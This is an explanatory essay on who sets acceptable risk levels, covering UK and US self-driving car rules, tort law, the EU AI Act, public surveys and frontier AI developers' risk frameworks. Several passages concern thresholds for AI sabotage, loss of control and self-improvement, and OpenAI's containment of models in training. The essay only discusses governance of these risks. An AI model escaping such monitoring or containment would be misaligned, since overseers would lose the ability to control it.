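In August 2022 the government proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver and gave people eight weeks to comment. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% of responses supported it, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. Only 66 responses were clear enough to classify, so about 37 were in favour and 26 against. The question was open-ended, and officials judged which answers amounted to support. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. The government kept its proposal, citing the balance of responses. That is a weak reason, since 66 self-selected respondents can't show what the country thinks.

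Parliament had more effect. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]*, as introduced in November 2023, required only that self-driving vehicles make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. It did not mention careful drivers, and the safety principles would have taken effect unless either House objected within 40 days. In January 2024 the government proposed changes in UK Parliament's amendment paper that made the careful and competent driver the legal minimum, listed the groups that ministers must consult, and required both Houses to approve the first set of principles. These changes are all now in the Act.

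Stricter proposals failed. Some members of the Lords wanted road safety to become "significantly better for all road users". According to Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024), the opposition in the Commons tried to replace "acceptably safe" with a "high" standard of safety. The government had already rejected similar wording in the Lords, saying it was open to interpretation. But "acceptably safe" is just as open to interpretation, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves most of that interpretation to a minister.

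The 2025 call for evidence could no longer lower the minimum, but it could have led ministers to set a higher standard. The government's summary of the 80 responses, in *Automated vehicles*, lists 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups or universities.

The Department for Transport also paid for workshops with 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that participants wanted the government to set the standard and did not trust safety information from manufacturers. They accepted the careful and competent driver as the standard only once they understood that this meant someone better than average. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought most drivers were careful and competent. The researchers sought a range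 of views and did not try to measure how common each one is.

Consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The trade body techUK supported the standard and asked for more guidance on applying it. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at Stewarts, argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that cars should have to take active steps to minimise risk. The draft says only that they should "seek to" do so.

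Ministers now have to decide what to change in the draft principles before Parliament votes on them. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) says he expects that vote in 2027. The Act lets the two Houses approve or reject the principles but not rewrite them. The Houses still have some leverage, because no minister can authorise a self-driving vehicle until the principles take effect. Later revisions will need less scrutiny, since they take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A future minister could use a revision to weaken the principles, but would need a new Act to set a standard below that of a careful and competent driver.

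The minister also decides whether each type of vehicle passes, and can suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspected problem; a single traffic offence is enough to justify this. Services that resemble taxis also need local consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion and disabled access, as well as road danger, among the criteria for giving that consent.

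### American recalls and exemptions

American manufacturers don't need the government's approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but none of them yet covers how well a self-driving system drives, so a robotaxi with a steering wheel can meet every federal standard and still drive badly.

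Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a car with no manual controls. Zoox itself certified that the car met federal safety standards, and in 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether it did. Just Auto reports that the agency closed the case in 2025 by granting an exemption, and that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards. Zoox then applied to run a commercial service. NHTSA (2026) took public comments until 10 April, and in July it granted a two-year exemption from parts of eight standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

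The legal test, as NHTSA states it, was whether the car would be at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. This compares the car with other cars, not with a careful driver. But NHTSA also attached a condition that lets it authorise Zoox's operations in stages as the technology matures, and Zoox must keep reporting data, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The agency therefore has more control in advance over Zoox's robotaxis than over Waymo's, which needed no exemption because they have ordinary controls. That makes little sense as safety policy, since a steering wheel doesn't help an empty car avoid a pedestrian. States can fill some of the gap, because Zoox still needs their permission and California requires several permits, according to the law firm Hunton.

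The planned federal standards for driving skills would apply to every company. Jonathan Morrison of NHTSA told Stillman that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so a minister's opinion that a car drives like a careful person would probably not qualify. Objective tests are fairer to manufacturers and harder for politicians to manipulate, but a developer can train its software to pass them.

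NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data for these standards. Hunton describes it to clients as the industry's chance to define standards for NHTSA before the agency imposes them. NHTSA also plans to ask for public comment, but companies may have shaped the tests by then.

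### What standards committees decide

Companies also have a large role in international standards. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and they nominate the experts who draft each standard. The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel, which a large carmaker can afford much more easily than a cycling charity. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members on the European committee on AI standards, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

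Standards committees rarely decide how many deaths are acceptable. They define terms, specify what evidence a developer must collect and describe ways of setting a limit. ISO 21448, for example, leaves the choice of acceptance criterion to the developer. But technical decisions can also settle questions of value. ISO 26262 leaves animals out of its definition of harm, and its hazard classes depend on an unstated judgement about acceptable risk. A regulator who accepts compliance with the standard as proof of safety also accepts that exclusion and that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

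It makes sense to leave much of this work to engineers. They know how a camera fails in low sun, and competitors on a committee have a motive to reject a test that would suit only one of them. But technical knowledge doesn't help engineers decide whether harm to a dog should count. Committees could identify the value judgements in each standard and leave them for a regulator to make.

### How courts set a level after an accident

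Courts usually consider whether a system was safe enough only after it has hurt somebody. The best-known test comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

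Suppose a town's stormwater controller relies on one water-level sensor. Each year there is a 5% chance that the sensor fails in a storm and the network floods a street, causing $2 million of damage. A second sensor would reduce the chance to 2%. Because some risk would remain, the right comparison is between the cost of the sensor and the loss it would prevent:

(0.05 − 0.02) × $2,000,000 = $60,000 a year

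The town is negligent without the second sensor if it costs $40,000 a year, but not if it costs $80,000. At the higher cost, residents who can sue only for negligence must bear the loss themselves. A regulator applying ALARP, with costs allowed to reach three times the benefit, would require the town to spend up to $180,000, and so could require a sensor that a court would not find the town negligent for omitting.

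Judges rarely calculate Hand's formula, and some reject the idea of weighing expected harm against the burden of precautions. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that a reasonable club could ignore so small a risk. Lord Reid added that if cricket there did create a substantial risk, the club should not play there at all, however hard the risk was to reduce.

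The risk of being punished by juries also discourages companies from writing down the safety trade-offs that outsiders most need to see. In 1973 Ford sent American regulators an analysis of fires in cars that rolled over. Ford estimated that a fix would cost $137 million and bring about $50 million in benefits, including the prevention of 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each. The public was appalled. Using today's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, would reverse the result, because preventing the deaths alone would be worth $2.6 billion and the fix would cost about $1 billion in today's prices. But a higher value might not have helped Ford in court. In experiments, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing costs against lives, even when the companies put a high value on each life.

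In Britain, many victims of self-driving cars won't have to prove negligence, because a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. But according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), the Act may not cover the taxis that Uber and the AI company Wayve have run in London since September, because each has a safety driver who monitors it. In theory, making operators pay for all the harm they cause leads to the same precautions as Hand's formula. A town that had to pay for every flood would buy the sensor at $40,000 but not at $80,000, without a judge having to calculate anything. This approach works only for harm that somebody can claim compensation for.

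### Acceptable residual risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves the first decision about acceptable risk to the provider, usually the company that develops the AI system. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The provider must then control the risks it can't remove, give users the information they need, and test the system against thresholds chosen in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

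The article doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify who judges it, but the duties fall on the provider, so the provider judges first. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also checks its own compliance, and public authorities can challenge the result later. Suppose a company sells software that controls the pressure in a city's drinking-water pipes, estimates that it will burst one main every two years, and judges this acceptable. An inspector can check whether the company considered misuse and ran its tests, but the article contains no figure the inspector could use to show that the limit should have been one burst in ten years. A European standard could provide a figure, or at least a method for setting one, and the standards committee would then make much of the decision.

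Article 9 will have little direct effect on self-driving cars, because the Act leaves them mainly to the law on vehicle approval. It does cover safety components in the supply of water, which may not include drainage. The article was due to apply from August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. (Developers of general-purpose AI set many of their own risk limits.)

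### How safe the public wants self-driving cars to be

If acceptable risk depends on what the public will accept, researchers can ask people directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China. They described traffic risks of different sizes, from either self-driving cars or human drivers, and recorded what share of respondents accepted each one. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of respondents to accept the risk.

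None of the respondents actually asked for cars four to five times as safe. The researchers calculated the figure from fitted curves, and small differences between such curves have large effects. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in risk, and self-driving cars get 10 points less acceptance than human drivers at the same risk. They then have to be

10^(10/15) ≈ 4.6 times as safe

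The answer would be 2.2 with a gap of 5 points and 10 with a gap of 15. People also find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and attitudes in China may differ from those elsewhere.

Half of the respondents in the same study wanted a much stricter standard, with the risk from self-driving cars about 100 times lower than the present risk of traffic. If British roads met that standard, they would have about 16 deaths a year instead of 1,602. If they were four to five times as safe as now, they would have 320 to 400. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which makes them 5.6 times as safe on that measure, so they would meet the looser standard but not the stricter one.

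A British survey found a similar demand for extra safety. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports how many people would be willing to use a self-driving car at different levels of safety:

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

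Most people in this survey would not ride in a self-driving car at the level of safety the British government has chosen. That should concern companies that hope to sell rides, but it doesn't show the standard is too low. Someone can refuse to ride in a self-driving car and still be content for it to drive past their house, or happily use one that cyclists object to. Some people also prefer to wait. Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of drivers planned to let the technology mature before they bought a self-driving car.

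Part of the demand for extra safety may come from overconfidence. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and found that many rated themselves as safer than the average driver. To them, a car that is only a little safer than average seems less safe than their own driving. Most of them can't be much safer than average, so a regulator should not delay a safer car just to match their estimates. Surveys are more useful for learning what worries people than for setting a numerical safety target.

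### Whose judgement should count

Experts have the best claim to estimate risks, but a much weaker claim to decide which risks are acceptable. An engineer may know that a basin will overflow once in 50 years without knowing whether the people living below it should put up with that. The public often gets the probabilities wrong, and defenders of expert control cite this in reply, but experts can correct those errors without taking over the decision. In the British workshops, people listened to an expert and asked questions before they judged the standard.

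Elected politicians have a better claim to weigh one group's interests against another's, since voters can remove them. But hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of vehicle safety standards, and ministers may have aims besides safety. In the document confirming its safety standard, the British government also forecast a self-driving industry worth up to £42 billion and 38,000 jobs by 2035. A minister who wants that industry has a motive to set a standard it can meet. Publishing the reasons for a decision and having an independent body check the results would reduce this problem, though not remove it. Elections also do a poor job of protecting minorities, such as cyclists in a country where most people drive.

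People exposed to a risk can therefore argue that they deserve more than one vote among millions. Suppose a new valve policy would save 20,000 upstream households an average of £10 a year each in flood damage, but cost 200 downstream households £500 a year each. In a simple vote, the upstream households would win by 100 to 1. If everyone exposed had a veto, the policy would fail, but so would almost any other policy, including the present one.

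The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have proposed a middle course, in which people's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. The downstream households would then have 50 times as many votes each. They would still lose, because the total stakes are

20,000 × £10 = £200,000 upstream, and 200 × £500 = £100,000 downstream

If votes are weighted by stakes, stakes are measured in money, and everyone votes for their own interests, the result is the same as that of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The weighting stops a large group with little at stake from overruling a small group with a lot, but it still allows an unfair outcome if total gains exceed total losses. Compensation would protect the downstream households better, and would cost each upstream household £5 a year, half of what it gains. Compensation is enough for flooded carpets, but where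 the risk is death, the exposed group needs a limit that the majority can't trade away.

Those who pay for the harm, such as insurers, have a different claim to decide how much risk is acceptable because, unlike most regulators or committee members, they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But insurers care only about harm that the law makes them pay for, and the amount they pay can be a poor guide to how bad the harm is. In England and Wales, bereavement damages for a death were set at £15,120 in 2020, and only a few close relatives can claim them. Killing a retired person with no dependants may therefore cost an insurer far less than leaving the same person needing care for years. Regulators can use insurers' prices to learn which cars crash more often, but should not use them to decide how much a death matters.

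### People and ecosystems without a vote

All of these claims to authority leave somebody out. The British Act requires ministers to consult representatives of vehicle businesses, road users and road-safety campaigners, but it doesn't require them to consult anyone representing other countries, future generations or the environment. This may not matter much for cars, since a crash mostly harms people at the scene. It matters more for stormwater, because rivers cross borders and drains can last for a century.

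Neighbouring countries have some rights under international law. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government must notify and consult its neighbours before it approves certain large projects that could seriously harm their environment. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice held that states must assess such harm in advance. The neighbour cannot veto the project under either rule. An operator could also send more sewage over the border without building anything, by changing the weights in an existing controller, and might never have to notify anyone.

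Future people can't object to decisions made now, so someone has to object on their behalf. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies take account of long-term effects and make recommendations. The bodies must respond, but they can reject the recommendations if they give reasons. This power is modest, but it makes officials explain decisions such as choosing a cheap drainage scheme that will leave a larger bill for people born in 2060.

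New Zealand went further in 2017 by making the Whanganui River a legal person, with one guardian nominated by the government and one by the Māori groups connected to the river. The guardians can act in the river's name, but they have to decide what is good for it, and followers of Singer would give them different advice about killing invasive fish than followers of Leopold would.

The state of Victoria, which includes Melbourne, has an environmental body that owns rights to water in the state's rivers and reservoirs. This body, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, decides when to release the water for the benefit of wildlife. A farmer or a city that wants more water can't simply outvote it. These rights help in a dry summer, when a river needs more water, but they give the body no power over a stormwater controller that sends too much into a creek during the breeding season.

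## Risk limits that AI developers set for general-purpose systems

A regulator can compare a robotaxi with human drivers on the same streets, but a general-purpose AI agent has no fixed operating area. One model might write valve-control software for a water company while helping a student on another continent plan a chemistry experiment. Some of its users will be trying to hurt people. No one person does all the work such a model does, so there is no competent and careful person to compare it with. Researchers also have no measure like miles driven for calculating its error rate.

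For now, the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly set their own limits.

### The missing baseline

People could attempt a chemical attack or hack a water company before they had AI to help them, so a sensible limit covers the risk that a model adds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the baseline for measuring this added risk is often unclear. It could be a world without today's AI systems, a world with them, or a world that also includes the models competitors are about to release.

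The leading developers have chosen different baselines for comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a beginner who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For the design of new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

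Risk can build up if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose each new model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by at most 0.2 percentage points, and ten companies release models one after another that each raise it by 0.1. If every company measures from the day before its own release, all ten pass, even though the chance has risen by one percentage point in total. If they all measure from the same year, the third company fails because the total increase has by then reached 0.3 points.

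Google DeepMind's fixed baseline only partly prevents this. When judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may be true of any one release, but ten companies could each reason the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

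### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. When they wrote in 2024, three leading developers had published capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have a clear risk threshold.

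The difference matters because a dangerous ability may lead to very little harm if few people want to misuse it or if safeguards stop them. Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a risk threshold first and using it to work out where the capability threshold should be. With invented figures, the steps are as follows:

1. The company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
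2. It models how such an attack could happen. Suppose 20 groups a year would try one with the model's help, and one in ten would get past the safeguards. That leaves two groups a year.
3. It divides the permitted risk between them. The model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000.
4. It looks for tests that would reveal a model giving more help than that.

The fourth step is nearly impossible to carry out directly. Even if the groups had no chance of success without the model, researchers would need to see about 60,000 attempts with it fail, without a single success, to be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 1 in 20,000. They therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the model answers technical questions. The second step is also weak, because the figure of 20 groups is a guess. Companies know more than intelligence agencies about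 what their models can do, but less about who might attempt an attack.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They still want companies to set a risk threshold as a secondary guide, because it measures every danger in the same units. Without one, a company could be a thousand times stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons without noticing. Setting the threshold before seeing test results also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that any result is acceptable. The company could still get the answer it wants by underestimating the risk, so they suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack.

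### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all organise their frameworks around capability thresholds, but they count different harms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Threats to human existence, or destabilised global systems | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
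| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and loss of human control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
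| Environmental damage | Not named | Counts only through its economic cost | Not named |

OpenAI's definition is the most specific, and it implies a dollar value for a life. The smallest amounts that fit its wording are about 2,000 deaths and $200 billion. If those are equally severe, one death is equivalent to $100 million of damage, about seven times the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. OpenAI probably didn't intend an exact exchange rate, but it must have some view of how deaths and damage compare to list them side by side.

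All three thresholds for harm are too high to cover the pollution of a river. In 2000 a man who had worked on the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, used a laptop and a radio to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways, killing fish and other wildlife. A model that let anyone do this could cause a lot of environmental damage without causing anywhere near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Developers may still block requests for help with such attacks under their ordinary usage rules, but they don't use those rules to decide whether to release a model.

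The frameworks are also vague about how much risk may remain after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of risk, supported by a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that dangerous users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A risk threshold would replace each of these phrases with something an outsider could check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a newsletter article on the 2025 version, similarly criticizes OpenAI for mostly leaving out how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

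In each company, insiders make the decision. Anthropic shares its risk reports with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Both must approve a report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers' models. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name its decision-makers, though Google (2026) says elsewhere that a "Launch Review forum" approves model releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

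### What happened when a model neared a threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to consider using the higher level. As it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its tests could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described work to strengthen its monitoring and containment of models in training. It was also rewriting the framework itself, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite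 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been involved in a separate security incident.)

OpenAI called the evidence about Astra preliminary. The capability threshold still gave a useful warning, but the 2025 framework didn't contain the safeguards that were supposed to follow. OpenAI has to write the standard for those safeguards itself, so it also decides when a halt can end.

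### Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since rapid progress could bring new dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic sets the trigger at double the earlier rate of progress, which means two years' progress in one. If training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate makes it

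9 × 9 = 81 times

as effective. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, or an AI researcher better than any human. With the same ninefold starting rate, five years' progress in one would be a factor of about 59,000. Google DeepMind's first threshold requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number.

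Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling, as long as AI research tools are a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic could meet the threshold because of models it hadn't yet built.

Outsiders would find this trigger hard to check. Evidence that Anthropic's models were improving on programming tasks twice as fast as a year earlier wouldn't establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the policy covers progress in all capabilities and compares it with a baseline of progress made without much help from AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into measurable terms.

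METR's review is good evidence that outside checks can correct a developer's account of its own risks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so the public can't repeat the assessment.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company commits to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Under the policy, it plans to keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and strengthen its security. It must also get an outside review whenever a risk report on such models leaves out important information.

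### Acceptance criteria in the EU's code of practice

Developers selling in Europe have to justify their limits to a regulator. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts. Under European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with these models, a developer must

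- define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what models can do, with at least one tier that its model hasn't reached;
- justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable;
- allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities or users who get round its safeguards;
- go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

For the main dangers, the code requires capability thresholds and makes risk thresholds optional. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and developers may express their estimates in words such as "moderate". One developer could accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack and another only 1 in 100,000, and both might write a plausible justification. The regulator can see those justifications, including an unredacted copy of each developer's framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,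 considers the chapter's requirements far stricter than current industry practice.

The code also mentions the environment and animal welfare, which the companies' frameworks do not. Developers must consider both when they list the systemic risks their models might pose, but they always have to assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer can therefore consider a threat to rivers, decide that it isn't systemic, and set no limit for it.

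### Extending a British limit to a million deaths

Since none of these documents contains a number, it is worth seeing what an existing criterion would imply. The British limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose the permitted frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, N:

F(N) = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)

For a pandemic or an attack that kills a million people, this gives

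F(1,000,000) = 1 in 100 million a year

This figure is open to doubt because the formula extrapolates the British criterion, which came from one political judgement, to a disaster 20,000 times as large. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, as in the Dutch rule for hazardous sites, the limit would be 1 in 2 trillion a year. Existing regulations differ even for much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

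The scope of the limit is also unclear. The British criterion covers a single site, but a million-death limit could apply to one model, one company or the whole industry. If 20 models each posed the maximum allowed risk, the total risk would be 1 in 5 million a year.

Even with an agreed limit, nobody could show that a model met it. A developer might produce a careful argument that the risk is 1 in 100 million a year. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is about

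0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million a year

which is 100 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Hansson's lifeboats are a response to the same problem, since they protect passengers when the calculation that the ship can't sink is wrong.

The calculation is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If a developer's own best estimate of the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the model would exceed the extended limit by a factor of 100,000, and no reasonable adjustment to the arithmetic would bring it near the limit. A defender of the model could still argue that its benefits outweigh the risk. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths a year, so if the model's medical discoveries saved 10,000 people a year,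 someone who compared only expected deaths and lives saved would release it. A risk-averse regulator might refuse, particularly if a safer model could make most of the same discoveries a few years later.

### Should developers choose their own limits?

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they can revise a policy much faster than a legislature can revise a law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Voluntary frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

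The ease of revision is also the main objection, because a company under commercial pressure can loosen a limit as it approaches. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February rewrite dropped this as an unconditional promise. Anthropic's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

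1. The risk of catastrophe depends on all developers together.
2. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The careful developer also becomes less able to do safety research and influence the rest.
4. A pause by one developer could therefore make the world less safe.
5. A developer should not promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

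The fourth step depends on how much riskier the other developers become. Suppose three developers each pose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to about 2%. The pause increases the total only if it raises the risk from each of the others above about 1.5%. That could happen if the paused developer's safety research was also reducing the others' risk, but Anthropic doesn't show that the effect would be that large. Every developer could also consider itself the careful one, and then none would pause.

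In July Anthropic also narrowed its research threshold to exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, explaining that progress in such cases might well continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. That reason is sensible, but because the company writes both the definition and the limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this improves the definition or loosens the limit.

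The argument about competitors is a much stronger case for rules that bind every developer than for letting each one choose its own risk limits. Anthropic largely agrees. Its policy states that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Without outside regulation, developers would set limits on risks, such as pandemics, that could kill people who have no vote on their boards.

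### The White House accord and the bills before Congress

The United States has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Outside auditors could help hold developers to such promises. An auditor can determine whether OpenAI followed its own rule about Critical models, but needs an outside standard to judge whether the rule was strict enough.

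Bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. A law could go further than voluntary commitments by making developers liable for the harm their models do or requiring approval before release. Liability would work better for an agent that floods a town than for one that helps start a pandemic. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion. No developer could pay that, so liability would give it little more reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent 100,000. Approval before release doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay, but the regulator would need a standard for approval and would have to choose a baseline that developers haven't agreed on.
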